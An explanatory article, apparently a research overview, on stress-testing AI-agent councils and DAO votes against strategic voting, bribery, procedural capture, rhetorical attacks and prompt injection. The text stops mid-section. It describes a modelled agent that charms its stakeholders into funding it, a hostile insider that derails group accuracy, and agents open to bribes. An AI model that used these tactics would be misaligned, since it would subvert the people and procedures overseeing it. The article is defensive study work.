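# Adversarial testing of voting and governance among AI agents

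## How AI agents make decisions by vote

Voting among AI agents turns the outputs of several AI systems into one decision. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with software around it that lets it act over several steps by reading documents, using tools and sending messages. In a voting group, it also has the right to propose, speak or vote. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) describes agents as delegated decision-makers that work without further human intervention once a user has set their purpose.

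A group of agents governs something when its decisions take effect, for example by moving money, releasing software, or putting a rule into force. A poll of chatbots is not governance if nobody acts on the result.

An imaginary council of nine agents at a software company must decide whether to release a finished product change now (A), release it after an audit (B) or cancel it (C). Each agent has one vote and instructions to protect a different priority, such as security, sales or a manageable workload for the support desk.

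### The stages of a vote

The best-documented votes of this general kind take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on a blockchain and usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) lists six stages in a DAO's vote: submission, discussion, voting, a check of turnout and approval, execution and, in some DAOs, a period for objections. The council's procedure is much the same, but setting the agenda is worth listing as a separate stage.

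1. *Proposal.* An agent or a person submits the change, with a description, the code and the test results.
2. *Agenda.* Someone fixes the list of options and the order in which the council takes them. If nobody lists the audit, the council can only release or cancel.
3. *Deliberation.* The agents exchange messages before the vote, or between one vote and the next.
4. *Ballot.* Each agent names one option, ranks all three, or splits its vote among them, depending on what the ballot allows.
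5. *Count.* The voting rule turns the ballots into one decision, provided that enough agents took part to meet the quorum, the least participation that makes a vote binding.
6. *Execution.* A person or a program carries out the result. In a DAO, programs on the blockchain called smart contracts do this automatically.
7. *Appeal.* Anyone with standing to object has a set time in which to contest the result.

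Designers can leave out stages such as human review. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a design for an AI-run organisation that accepts the agents' combined evaluation directly as its final decision. Any errors from earlier stages then carry through to that decision and take effect.

The voting rule can change the outcome even when the agents' rankings stay the same, though people tend to treat it as a formality. Suppose four of the nine agents rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. ("Rank" means that the agent's model and instructions lead it to put one option above another, and implies nothing about an inner life.) If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If the rule requires a majority of five, A and B go to a run-off. The two agents whose first choice was C now back B, which wins by five to four. The company ships tonight under the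 first rule and calls in an auditor under the second.

### Three uses of voting

Was A the wrong result? That depends on what the vote was for, and groups of agents vote for at least three purposes.

One use of voting is to pool judgements about a fact. Suppose the council asks whether the change will delete customer records. The question has a true answer, and a majority can be more likely to find it than a single agent. If each of nine agents is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Much of the engineering literature concerns this use. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, call majority voting over a model's sampled answers the dominant way of combining them when no answer key is available. Their own rule, which lets voters pass weight to one another, beat it by 1.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro,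 a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Such a vote fails when its result is false. Because honest groups also make mistakes, the damage an attacker does is the drop in accuracy from what the same group would achieve undisturbed.

Another purpose of voting is to settle conflicting aims. The nine agents may agree on every fact about the change and still disagree, because the sales agent's instructions put speed first and the security agent's put caution first. Even in principle, there is no independently correct answer to check the result against. The result is wrong if it differs from what the agreed rule would have produced from the members' real aims, for instance because a voter misreported its ranking or someone voted without the right to. In the worked case, A is correct under the first rule and B is correct under the second, but it would be wrong to switch rules after seeing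 the ballots.

Groups also vote to allocate authority or resources, such as who holds the key that releases software or which team gets the budget. About a fifth of the DAO proposals that Capponi and colleagues collected were categorized as funding requests or treasury management. Such a vote goes wrong when it gives power or money to a party that would not have received it under a fair procedure. The error can compound, since the winner may have more influence over the next vote. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how stakeholders might govern a deployed agent, treats this feedback loop as its central open problem. In this loop, the agent persuades the people whose contributions govern it, or performs for them, and the vote it has influenced then funds it.

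Real decisions mix questions of fact, aims and authority. The council's choice depends partly on a fact (whether there is a bug) and partly on aims (how much delay matters), and option B also gives an auditor a say over the release in a way that is easy to miss. A tester who scores only the factual part will miss an attack on the other two.

### What researchers have built

Capponi and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments described here. They had one AI agent, built on OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini model, judge 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the agent gathered the text, the forum discussion, the course of the voting and market data, then chose one option and wrote a justification. It cast no real votes. Its choice matched the actual outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

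That result looks better than it is, because most of these votes were not close. On average, the winning option had 94% of the voting power behind it. The agent agreed with the outcome on 99.1% of two-option proposals that called for a change to the organisation's protocol, and on 63.7% of those that did not. Among the 156 proposals where the winning side had at most 60% of the voting power, agreement fell to 54.2%. Capponi and colleagues maintain that the agent keeps its advantage over typical human voters under such stricter tests, but they give no human rate for those 156 proposals. An attacker also has the best chance of changing the outcome when a vote is close.

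Capponi and colleagues also had the agent decide at the start of each vote, before it could see any discussion or running tally. Only 134 of these decisions (4%) differed from the ones it made at the end, so ordinary debate rarely changed its vote. The early decisions agreed with the outcome 91.7% of the time. The test doesn't show how the agent would respond to debate designed to mislead it, and the researchers list adversarial prompts among their plans for future work.

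Monolith, a public website run by the MIT Media Lab, comes closer to group voting than a single simulated voter does. According to the lab's *How the Human Window Works*, the AI agents vote first and the site publishes their result. Invited humans then put weight on options or delegate up to 95% of their vote to the agents. When voting closes, the agents see the overall human turnout and may pass some of their own vote back to the humans before the final count. *Propagational Proxy Voting* (Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues, 2025) proposed the counting rule, which lets a voter split one vote into fractions among options and other participants.

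One Monolith round closely resembles the council's problem. In MIT Media Lab's *Launch Risk Posture*, a fictional online learning cooperative must decide how to release a file-sharing feature, and the five options include a full launch, a delay for independent review and a small pilot. The site sampled each model eight times, and GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the pilot every time. The third model, Grok 4.5, timed out and no human voted, so the pilot won with two votes of a possible three. According to the results page, there was "no gold answer", or correct answer, to check the result against. The votes therefore show that the two models agreed with each other and were consistent across samples, but not whether they were right.

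MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* shows that only one human has used the voting window in 16 decided rounds. That person voted in the first round, *Which code-driven improvement would most increase monolith's ability to create attention-grabbing autonomous decisions?* They gave the largest share of their ballot to a public feed of decisions and split the rest equally between the models' favourite and the models themselves. The models' favourite, a feedback loop based on audience engagement, won by 2.57 votes to 0.43. In the later rounds that the dashboard lists, the voting models also wrote the topics and options. The site's autonomous mode is currently off.

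In a third line of work, researchers build small simulated societies whose agents write their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) puts five agents in charge of a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and an agent that falls short with no savings left is permanently out of the game. After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose a law in the form of a short computer program. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game, rejects invalid laws and shows the voters a preview of the effects. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically in every later round.

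When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of the self-governing groups lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could talk but not pass laws. The difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for his six comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five members, only 2.5% of the self-governing groups did so. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the others, then voted those laws down.

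Rehm's follow-up experiment matters more for anyone who wants to attack a vote. He took one removal law and varied when the removal would happen. If it would happen at once, the preview named the victim, and 8% of ballots approved the law. If it would happen only in a future crisis, the ballot showed no effects, and approval rose to 55%. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. The presentation and timing of the proposal were enough to shift the vote without anyone lying to the agents or bribing them.

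Other projects study parts of the same problem, usually without an adversary. Democracy-in-Silico holds elections among agents, but Rehm says the results trigger no executable action. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, tested a voting protocol for shared knowledge bases only in simulation and without its deliberation stage. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent self-government, points out that an earlier agent legislature, De CivAI, had no adversarial testing, and that GEDI, a comparison of voting rules, used only sincere voters. Rehm notes that *AgentCity* itself reports no completed evaluation.

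### How much is deployed

AI agents take very little part in governance, as far as anyone has measured. The most careful count comes from *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026. It classifies 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and have a traded token. Of the 750 projects with a usable description, 91 mention governance, voting or proposals, and 44 of those do so in a sentence that also names an agent. Shen and colleagues read those 44 descriptions and found that 23 only give token holders a vote, 11 describe rules for agents, and 10 describe agents that take part in governing. Excluding one large general-purpose blockchain, those ten projects account for $50.0 million of the classified projects' total market value of $15.46 billion.

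Even these are descriptions, which are weaker evidence than observed votes. For adaptive governance, in which agents study past participation and recommend changes to the voting rules, Shen and colleagues found vendor material from several projects but "no deployment we could verify". The survey would miss a company that lets agents vote on its internal decisions, because such a company issues no token. Deployment could therefore be wider than the survey shows, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

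At least one case involves real voting power. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, lent 7,000,000 of its ARB voting tokens for a year to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon. The loan was meant to give more people a say. Event Horizon then turned to AI agents. *Event Horizon Updates* describes giving each human voter an AI "consul" that keeps representing the voter's wishes until told otherwise. In the forum thread *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, Event Horizon said that nearly all the agent voting features being discussed were already live.

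Some members objected. *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked the DAO to formally approve the change of course and possibly cut the pool's voting power. The pool was then the DAO's 19th-largest delegate. One delegate replied in the same thread that the move to agents had never been part of the mandate, and voted to wind the scheme down. Members could object without alleging an attack, because voting power granted for one purpose had come to serve another and they were deciding on it only afterwards.

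Security research on such systems is also thin. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on agents and blockchains and found isolated studies of AI in governance, but no unified account of the security problems that arise when agents are participants rather than just tools.

### Where an attack enters

Someone who wants the council to release a flawed change tonight can interfere at several points in the sequence, and the four classes of attack differ mainly in which point they target.

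- *Vote manipulation* acts at the ballot and the count, where the attacker changes the result through insincere or bought ballots, or through extra or colluding voters.
- *Procedural capture* acts mostly before the first ballot, when the attacker gains control of what the council votes on, when, by whom or under which rule.
- A *rhetorical attack* acts during deliberation, when the attacker changes the votes of honest agents with messages that persuade without giving good reasons.
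- *Prompt injection*, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates in the setting of democratic deliberation, can act at any stage where an agent reads something, because the attacker places text in that material which the agent obeys as an instruction.

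## Why a voting procedure should be attacked before it is trusted

The council of nine agents could vote well for months and still be easy to rig. If nobody tried to rig it in that time, its good record is evidence of the members' competence and tells the company nothing about their resistance. The case for attacking the procedure on purpose, before its votes bind anyone, has four premises:

1. Some participants will gain from a wrong result.
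2. A procedure that works among cooperative agents may fail against one hostile member.
3. Experience with human institutions does not carry over unchanged.
4. Some decisions are irreversible.

If all four premises hold, whoever grants the authority needs evidence beforehand that the procedure resists attack, and must get that evidence by attacking it. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and for some votes the objections are sound.

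### Who gains from a wrong result

Several parties around the council would benefit from a bad release. The contractor who wrote the change may get paid when it ships, and the sales agent benefits from an early release. Even a member with no ill intent can gain by misreporting its ranking, because under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more possible winners sometimes rewards an insincere ballot.

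The agent being voted on may also gain from the result. *Resourced Authority* models a group of people who decide each period whether a deployed agent may run and how much computing power it gets. Each person holds a governance currency and can stake it on letting the agent run or on halting it. The agent has no currency and no vote. The support on each side is the square of the summed square roots of the stakes, (Σ√c)², so many small stakes can outweigh one large one. Five supporters who stake 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100 units of support, while one objector who stakes 36 produces only 36. The agent runs if the support for it reaches a minimum and leads the opposition by a set margin. A bigger lead gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that the stakes can't raise.

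The agent can't stake anything, but it can still drive the feedback loop described earlier, because its past behaviour is among the strongest evidence people have of its worth. It can also fake a surge in public support.

In the model, the defence is a bound on this influence. Let θ be the list of values that the stakeholders would assign to the agent if it did not influence their opinions, and θ̃ the list they assign after it has. The procedure is δ-robust if it reaches the same decision under both lists whenever they differ by no more than δ. So δ is the largest shift in opinion that the procedure must withstand. One obvious way for the agent to shift these values is a misleading show of good behaviour.

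An agent can change the result by slightly shifting how a few people value it. Imagine three people who each value the agent at 4, one who expects to lose 36 from it and two who don't care. If stakes match values, support is (3 × 2)² = 36 and opposition is also 36. The agent needs a lead of 20, so it does not run. Now it charms the two indifferent people into valuing it at 1 each. Support rises to (6 + 1 + 1)² = 64, the lead is 28, and the agent runs. Adding 2 units of value through persuasion raised support by 28 units. The formula that stops a rich minority from buying the vote also lets an agent gain a lot of support by persuading many people slightly.

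*Resourced Authority* does not prove that any procedure is robust in this sense. A gate that looks only at stakes can't be robust for every electorate, because an electorate just short of the threshold will cross it after a tiny shift. The paper's partial remedies, which include settling liability on verified outcomes instead of opinion, depend on someone who can credibly judge whether the agent did harm. The model establishes an incentive and a route, but the paper has no data on how often real agents take that route.

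A voting procedure can face hostile voters even if well-aligned models (models whose training has made them reliably honest and helpful) won't try to rig votes themselves, because an agent may faithfully serve a dishonest operator. People already attack agents for gain or mischief. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites 1,184 malicious add-ons in one attack on OpenClaw, an open ecosystem in which independently run agents share tools, though the attackers targeted tools rather than ballots. The good alignment of the other voters doesn't offer much protection either. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one trained insider cut a debating group's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 69% to 25%, even though the final count included only the honest agents' answers.

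The objection is reasonable where one company runs all nine agents, writes everything they read and accepts no outside proposals. Few real councils would be that closed, and ours reads code from a contractor.

### What one hostile member can do

Most frameworks for groups of agents assume that the participants share a goal, according to *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026). In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their agents had to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent began with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, all agents announced a proposal with a justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same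 number and one of them had started with it.

Groups of agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no attacker present, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. When Berdoz and colleagues then added hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, a single attacker made the success rate collapse.

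The attackers mostly stopped the group from deciding and rarely got it to settle on an illegitimate number. With one attacker among nine agents, six votes end the game, so the attacker could not block a decision by withholding its vote. Instead, its proposals and justifications kept the eight honest agents from converging or from recognising that they had converged. Whether a stalled vote helps an attacker depends on what happens when the group doesn't decide. If the council's software ships automatically unless the council objects by midnight, a saboteur who wants the release only has to keep the council from agreeing to object before then.

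The experiment also compared prompts that warned the agents about possible hostile members with prompts that didn't. With no attacker in the group, the warning lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Designers should therefore worry that telling agents to be suspicious can make a group less successful even when nobody attacks.

The experiments by Berdoz and colleagues used two small models from one family, one hostile strategy and 25 runs for each setting with attackers. A sceptic can say that breaking a toy system proves little about a serious one, and that a system which survives a scripted attacker has survived only that script. Johnson's simulation of his curation protocol better supports the sceptic's doubts. Johnson reports that no agent in any run triggered the protocol's escalating sanctions, which range from warnings to bans, and that switching them off therefore changed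 nothing. By his account, the simulation never tested this safeguard, though his results tables list a few per cent of honest or malfunctioning agents as wrongly sanctioned, which is hard to reconcile with that report.

The sceptic is wrong to dismiss successful attacks. If an attack succeeds against the agents, prompts and rules that a company plans to deploy, the company knows that the weakness exists, however artificial the attacker was. It can also use what it found to improve its defences. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents on transcripts of an attack they had designed, which largely stopped both that attack and the strongest earlier one they had tried. The sceptic is right that a failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion, and a simulation with scripted voters in place of language models can't settle how language models will respond to an argument.

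### How agents differ from human voters

People have long run elections, committees and online communities, and some of their safeguards could be reused among AI agents. Johnson's companion review, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), screened 160 papers to see which defences from platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit would work among agents. Some do, but four differences between human and agent communities undermine others.

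Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may begin its next session unaware that it was sanctioned. A human editor who loses voting rights for a week remembers it and may behave better to avoid a repeat. Johnson concludes that, because agents can't be relied on to learn this way, the system has to enforce the sanction itself by blocking the agent's access. The threat of punishment may still deter the agent's operator.

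Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so nine agents built on it may all overlook a bug that one of nine human reviewers, with their different training and blind spots, might catch. A large majority among such agents therefore gives less assurance than its size suggests.

Agents also tend to agree with whoever has spoken, which researchers call sycophancy. People do this too, but agents do it readily enough to damage deliberation. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of failed group work by cause. In 2,677 of these records, the group reached its decision in a flawed way, and in 1,053 of those, agents agreed because others had, without checking the answer. The counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often a typical group makes this mistake. They do suggest that an attacker could sway a group with little effort by speaking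 early and sounding sure.

Finally, an operator can replace a banned agent in seconds at almost no cost, whereas a person expelled from a community loses a name, friends and years of standing. Johnson limits the damage by giving newcomers the smallest permitted voting weight, w, so that m fake members together hold no more than m × w until they earn a record. But if w is a tenth of an established member's weight, 91 newcomers can outvote a council of nine established members. Johnson accepts that the limit on each identity helps little when identities are nearly free, and recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how fast they can create agents.

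Johnson also tried his protocol on human data, and the result shows why such data can't replace a test with agents. He replayed 202,315 ratings from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate corrections to posts. A simple majority matched the programme's decisions on 99.1% of 1,670 notes, and his protocol matched them on 98.9%. In his simulation with hostile and sycophantic agents, the protocol beat simple majority by 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points on the share of accepted items that were good. The human ratings contained almost nothing for the protocol's special defences to correct. Part of the reason is that Community Notes raters can't easily see one another's ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference between people and models. Johnson also wrote the sycophancy into his simulated agents, so the test assumes that behaviour.

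A designer can reduce these differences by giving agents memory, mixing models from several companies and verifying who operates each one. The council would then be more like a human committee, which would weaken the premise. But these changes also add weak points. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that almost all the memory systems it covers lack code for deciding whether an entry is authorised, whether a stored lesson is true or how to undo a bad one. An attacker could plant a lie in the same memory that lets an agent remember a sanction. Human experience is still a good source of ideas for safeguards, but they must be tested on agents.

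### Decisions that nobody can undo

If the council approves a change that deletes customer records and no backup exists, a later vote can't restore them. A later vote also can't retract a published password or recover a payment to a stranger who has disappeared. A company therefore can't wait until after the first attack to repair a procedure it uses for such decisions.

*Resourced Authority* restricts its mechanism to agents whose effects are consequential but reversible, and leaves catastrophic or irreversible harm to a safety limit that no amount of support can override. This approach is a reason to test voting procedures, but also an alternative to testing them. For the worst outcomes, it may be better not to put the decision to a vote at all, however many attacks the procedure has survived.

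A human veto can protect against a rigged vote when a person must approve each result before it takes effect, decisions are few, and the person has time to check the facts without relying on what the agents wrote. It works less well when the veto comes after execution has begun. *Resourced Authority* concedes that an agent may complete some actions before a halt takes effect, and it deliberately makes the halt a pause with a review instead of an instant stop, partly so that people can't abuse it. The paper's voters are all human, and it warns that they can be manipulated, so a person who relies on the council's summary when deciding whether to veto may be as easy to mislead as the council's members. A veto also can't supply an option that an attacker kept off the agenda, or produce a decision when the attacker has stalled the vote. A company should therefore include the person with the veto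 in the test and see whether they catch a rigged result.

The strongest objection to such testing is that the stakes are sometimes low. Suppose the council also votes on the wording of 200 help pages a year, an attacker could flip one vote in twenty, and correcting a page costs $50. The expected loss is 200 × 0.05 × $50 = $500 a year, less than a serious test would cost. Johnson's protocol also applies less scrutiny where less is needed. By default it accepts a contribution if nobody objects within a set period, for example three hours for an ordinary topic and six for a sensitive one. It holds a formal vote only after an objection or when there is another reason to take more care. His simulation did not include this fast route.

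For votes like these, the company can skip the elaborate attack if someone will notice a mistake, the correction restores what was lost, and a wrong result gives nobody more power over the next vote. The last condition rules out many budget decisions, even small ones. The company also has to keep serious votes from being treated as routine. If the contractor can file the release as a minor text change, the release will go through the untested procedure. Ruan expects hostile agents to treat every institution as an obstacle to get around, and wants designers to make resistance a basic requirement and build it in before habits become fixed. For the council, that means starting with the help pages and getting the release key only after people have tried hard to make the council release something it shouldn't.

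## Strategic voting, vote trading and bribery

A council member can change the council's decision without breaking any procedural rule. One way is strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that misstates one's preference to get a better result. Any agent with a vote can do this.

Suppose four of the nine agents rank the options A, B, C (release now, audit first, cancel), four rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. The option with the most first choices wins, and a tie goes to the alphabetically first option. If every agent votes sincerely, A and B get four votes each and A wins the tie. The ninth agent ranks A last, but if it votes for B, its second choice, B wins five to four.

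*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines a profitable manipulation as a ballot q that elects a winner the agent truly prefers to the one its sincere ballot b would elect, with the other voters' ballots P held fixed. If f is the voting rule and ≻ is the agent's true preference, the condition is f(q, P) ≻ f(b, P).

The ninth agent's vote for B could also have an innocent explanation. The agent may have misread the rule. It may have compromised, telling the council that it still prefers C but will accept B to end the matter. Or it may have bargained openly, offering its vote in front of everyone in return for a say over who does the audit. The ballot looks the same in every case, so a tester needs the messages and a record of the agent's ranking from before the vote to tell which explanation is right.

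### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by casting insincere ballots under any voting rule that picks one winner without using chance, accepts every possible ranking from every voter, and allows at least three options to win. The only exception is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets its favourite.

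The worked example shows roughly why. The ninth agent ranks B above A on both its sincere ballot (C, B, A) and its insincere one (B, C, A). It moved only C, yet that changed whether A or B won. A rule is open to manipulation when the contest between two options depends on where voters rank a third. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), the proof shows that a rule is safe from insincere ballots only if it has no such dependence and elects any option that everyone ranks first. Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem then implies that only a dictatorship meets both conditions when there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order.

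A simple majority vote between two options gives no voter a reason to lie, because there is no third option to move up or down in a ranking. Whoever picks the two options then holds much of the power.

The theorem shows that a voter has an opportunity to vote strategically in at least one situation. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) points out that this shows little about how often such opportunities arise or how hard they are to spot.

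*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves a minimum for how often voters can gain by lying under rules that treat all options alike. If n voters rank q ≥ 4 options at random, the chance that someone can gain by lying is at least 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³q⁻³⁰, where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. For nine voters and four options, that guarantees a chance of only about 10⁻²⁵. The real chance may be far higher, so the minimum is no practical guide to a small council. It does show that opportunities to gain by lying don't vanish quickly as electorates grow.

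When a voter can gain by lying, finding a lie that works may take little skill. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built 300 five-voter elections in which one chosen voter could gain by lying, and calculated that a ballot picked at random would improve that voter's result 22% of the time. They included only elections that could be manipulated, so the figure doesn't measure how often such elections occur.

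The theorem also does not show that manipulation is harmful. In the example, five of the nine agents prefer B to A, so the ninth agent's insincere vote gave the majority what it wanted. Manipulation is harder to defend when the same rankings are scored by the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second.

| Ballots under the Borda count | A | B | C | Winner |
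|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sincere | 12 | 13 | 2 | B |
| One supporter of A moves B to last place | 12 | 12 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
| All eight supporters of A and B move their rival to last place | 8 | 9 | 10 | C |

One agent voting insincerely overturns the majority's choice. If all eight use the same tactic, the council cancels a change that eight of its nine members didn't want cancelled.

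The weakness also affects many public rankings of language models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that these rankings combine users' votes on pairs of answers by a method that amounts to a Borda count, and demonstrates that users can raise a model's rank by voting insincerely on matches that don't include it.

### Two ways around the theorem

One way to prevent manipulation is to restrict the rankings that voters may hold. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from that voter's favourite in either direction. If all preferences have this shape, some voting rules are immune to manipulation, as *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) notes. The standard example is the median rule, which lines up the voters' favourites and chooses the middle one.

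The council's rankings happen to fit when the options are ordered as release (A), audit (B) and cancellation (C). Four of the nine agents favour A, four favour B and one favours C, so the median, the fifth favourite in that order, is B. The ninth agent can't pull the result towards C, and a supporter of A who pretends to favour another option either moves the median away from A or leaves it unchanged. Plurality (the rule that counts first choices) was open to manipulation on the same rankings, so the shape of the preferences prevents manipulation only if the voting rule uses it.

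However, real preferences may not fit on a line. Suppose the support-desk agent would accept a release or a cancellation but strongly opposes the audit, because customers would spend weeks asking when the feature is coming. Its ranking A, C, B has no single peak. The council can refuse such a ballot, which excludes a real preference, or accept it and lose the guarantee.

A voting rule can also discourage strategic voting by using chance, an approach Gibbard studied in a 1977 paper. In the simplest scheme, the council draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. No agent has a reason to lie, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it wants its true favourite on top. But if one agent wants to cancel a change that the other eight would rather release or audit, the change has a one-in-nine chance of being cancelled. A hostile agent also gets whatever it likes from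 the agenda one time in nine, without persuading anyone. That risk may be tolerable when the council is choosing the wording of a help page, but hardly when it is deciding whether to delete customer records.

### Computational difficulty as a defence

Even if voters can gain by lying about their preferences, a voting rule might make useful lies hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, presented a rule under which the winner is quick to compute but finding a profitable manipulation is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. They also showed that many standard rules lack this protection. According to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option and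 transfers its ballots to their next choices, is one of the very few rules that are this hard for even a single manipulator.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so the particular election an attacker faces may still be easy to manipulate. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, examined how hard manipulation is in practice, and his results increased his doubt that complexity is a barrier. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008), however, defends worst-case results as a first step and argues that a heuristic's frequent success doesn't prove that the problem is easy on average.

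That dispute matters for elections with many options, but not for a small council. Three options can be ranked in six ways and five in 120. An agent that knows the other ballots can try every ranking and keep the best one, which is how Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' scoring program finds the right answers. *Llull and Copeland Voting* also justified the defence by arguing that attackers would be software agents with neither human intuition nor the power to solve NP-hard problems. Today's agents can write and run a search program, and one operator can copy that program to any number of agents.

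A manipulator usually doesn't know how the others will vote. Holliday and colleagues measured how much this protects a group. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options, under eight voting rules. Each network was given its own preferences and one kind of partial information about everyone else's, such as which option in each pair the majority preferred.

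For two of the three ways of generating preferences, that pairwise information was enough for large networks to profit under all eight rules, including Nanson's method, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options can grow. Profits varied greatly. The Borda count was highly manipulable. Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, resisted poorly informed networks well, but a manipulator with full information could exploit it. The most resistant rules overall were Split Cycle and Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

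These networks were not language models, and each faced only sincere voters. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically, and readily available computation makes that more likely. The last row of the Borda table shows one possible outcome. Their results also suggest that deliberation helps manipulators, because agents that announce their rankings in debate reveal the pairwise information a manipulator needs.

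### Bribery and vote trading

A strategic voter tries to get the outcome it prefers, while in bribery an attacker pays voters to support the outcome the attacker prefers. Each voter has a price, and the attacker needs to find the cheapest set of votes that changes the winner.

Suppose B leads A by five votes to four, and the contractor who wrote the change earns $30,000 if the council releases it. The contractor has to buy one vote from B's supporters for A to win, but would have to buy three if B led by seven to two. At $5,000 a vote, the attack is profitable in both cases. At $12,000 a vote, it is profitable only when B leads by five to four. Safeguards can therefore work by raising the price of a vote, raising the number of votes an attacker needs or lowering the value of winning.

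*Coalition Tactics* (2026) builds partly on research into swap bribery, which uses a finer price list than this. The attacker pays for each exchange of neighbouring options in a ranking. Turning A, B, C into B, A, C takes one exchange, and turning it into C, B, A takes three. *Llull and Copeland Voting* showed that finding the best bribe is computationally hard under some rules that compare options in pairs, but this doesn't protect small groups either. Nine agents ranking three options can produce 6⁹ combinations of ballots, about ten million, and a program can check them all.

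A voting rule that is immune to strategic voting can still be open to bribery. The median rule gives an agent no motive of its own to lie about its favourite, but the contractor can pay one supporter of B to name A. Five of the nine agents then name A, and the median moves to A.

An agent usually has no bank account, but it may accept a bribe of whatever its instructions tell it to gather, such as points, budget or computing time. An attacker can also bribe the operator, who can rewrite the agent's instructions once and control every later vote.

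In vote trading, one agent votes as another wants in return for that agent's vote on a different question. Suppose the sales agent badly wants the release and cares little which security scanner the company buys, while the security agent cares more about the scanner. They privately agree that both will vote for the release and for the security agent's preferred scanner. The trade can leave both better off in their own view but harm the other seven agents, who assume the two majorities reflect what the voters think of each question. If the pair announce the trade, the council can judge the two decisions together. On a question of fact, such as whether the change deletes records, even an announced trade undermines the vote, because a traded vote is not evidence about the answer.

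Vote buyers and vote traders both need to know that the other side voted as agreed. This is hard to check with a secret ballot but easy with a public one, where a smart contract could release the payment automatically once the agreed vote appeared.

### What language models do with their votes

Experiments on how models use their votes began only recently. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents make laws for hard cases in AI regulation, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earns its author ten points, and a tied or undecided vote earns each agent five. The agents see all earlier votes, arguments and scores. Hota and Jokinen tested groups of five copies of one model and groups of ten different models, all open-source.

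Reciprocity, measured as the share of opportunities in which an agent returned a vote to someone who had backed it in the previous round, was 45% in same-model groups and 16% in mixed ones. An agent voting at random would return a given vote 20% of the time among five proposals and 10% among ten, so the excess in the mixed groups is small. Alliances in the mixed groups were loose. Agents joined or left the winning bloc in 39% of the possible rounds, and after first joining they stayed aligned for about 55% of the remaining rounds.

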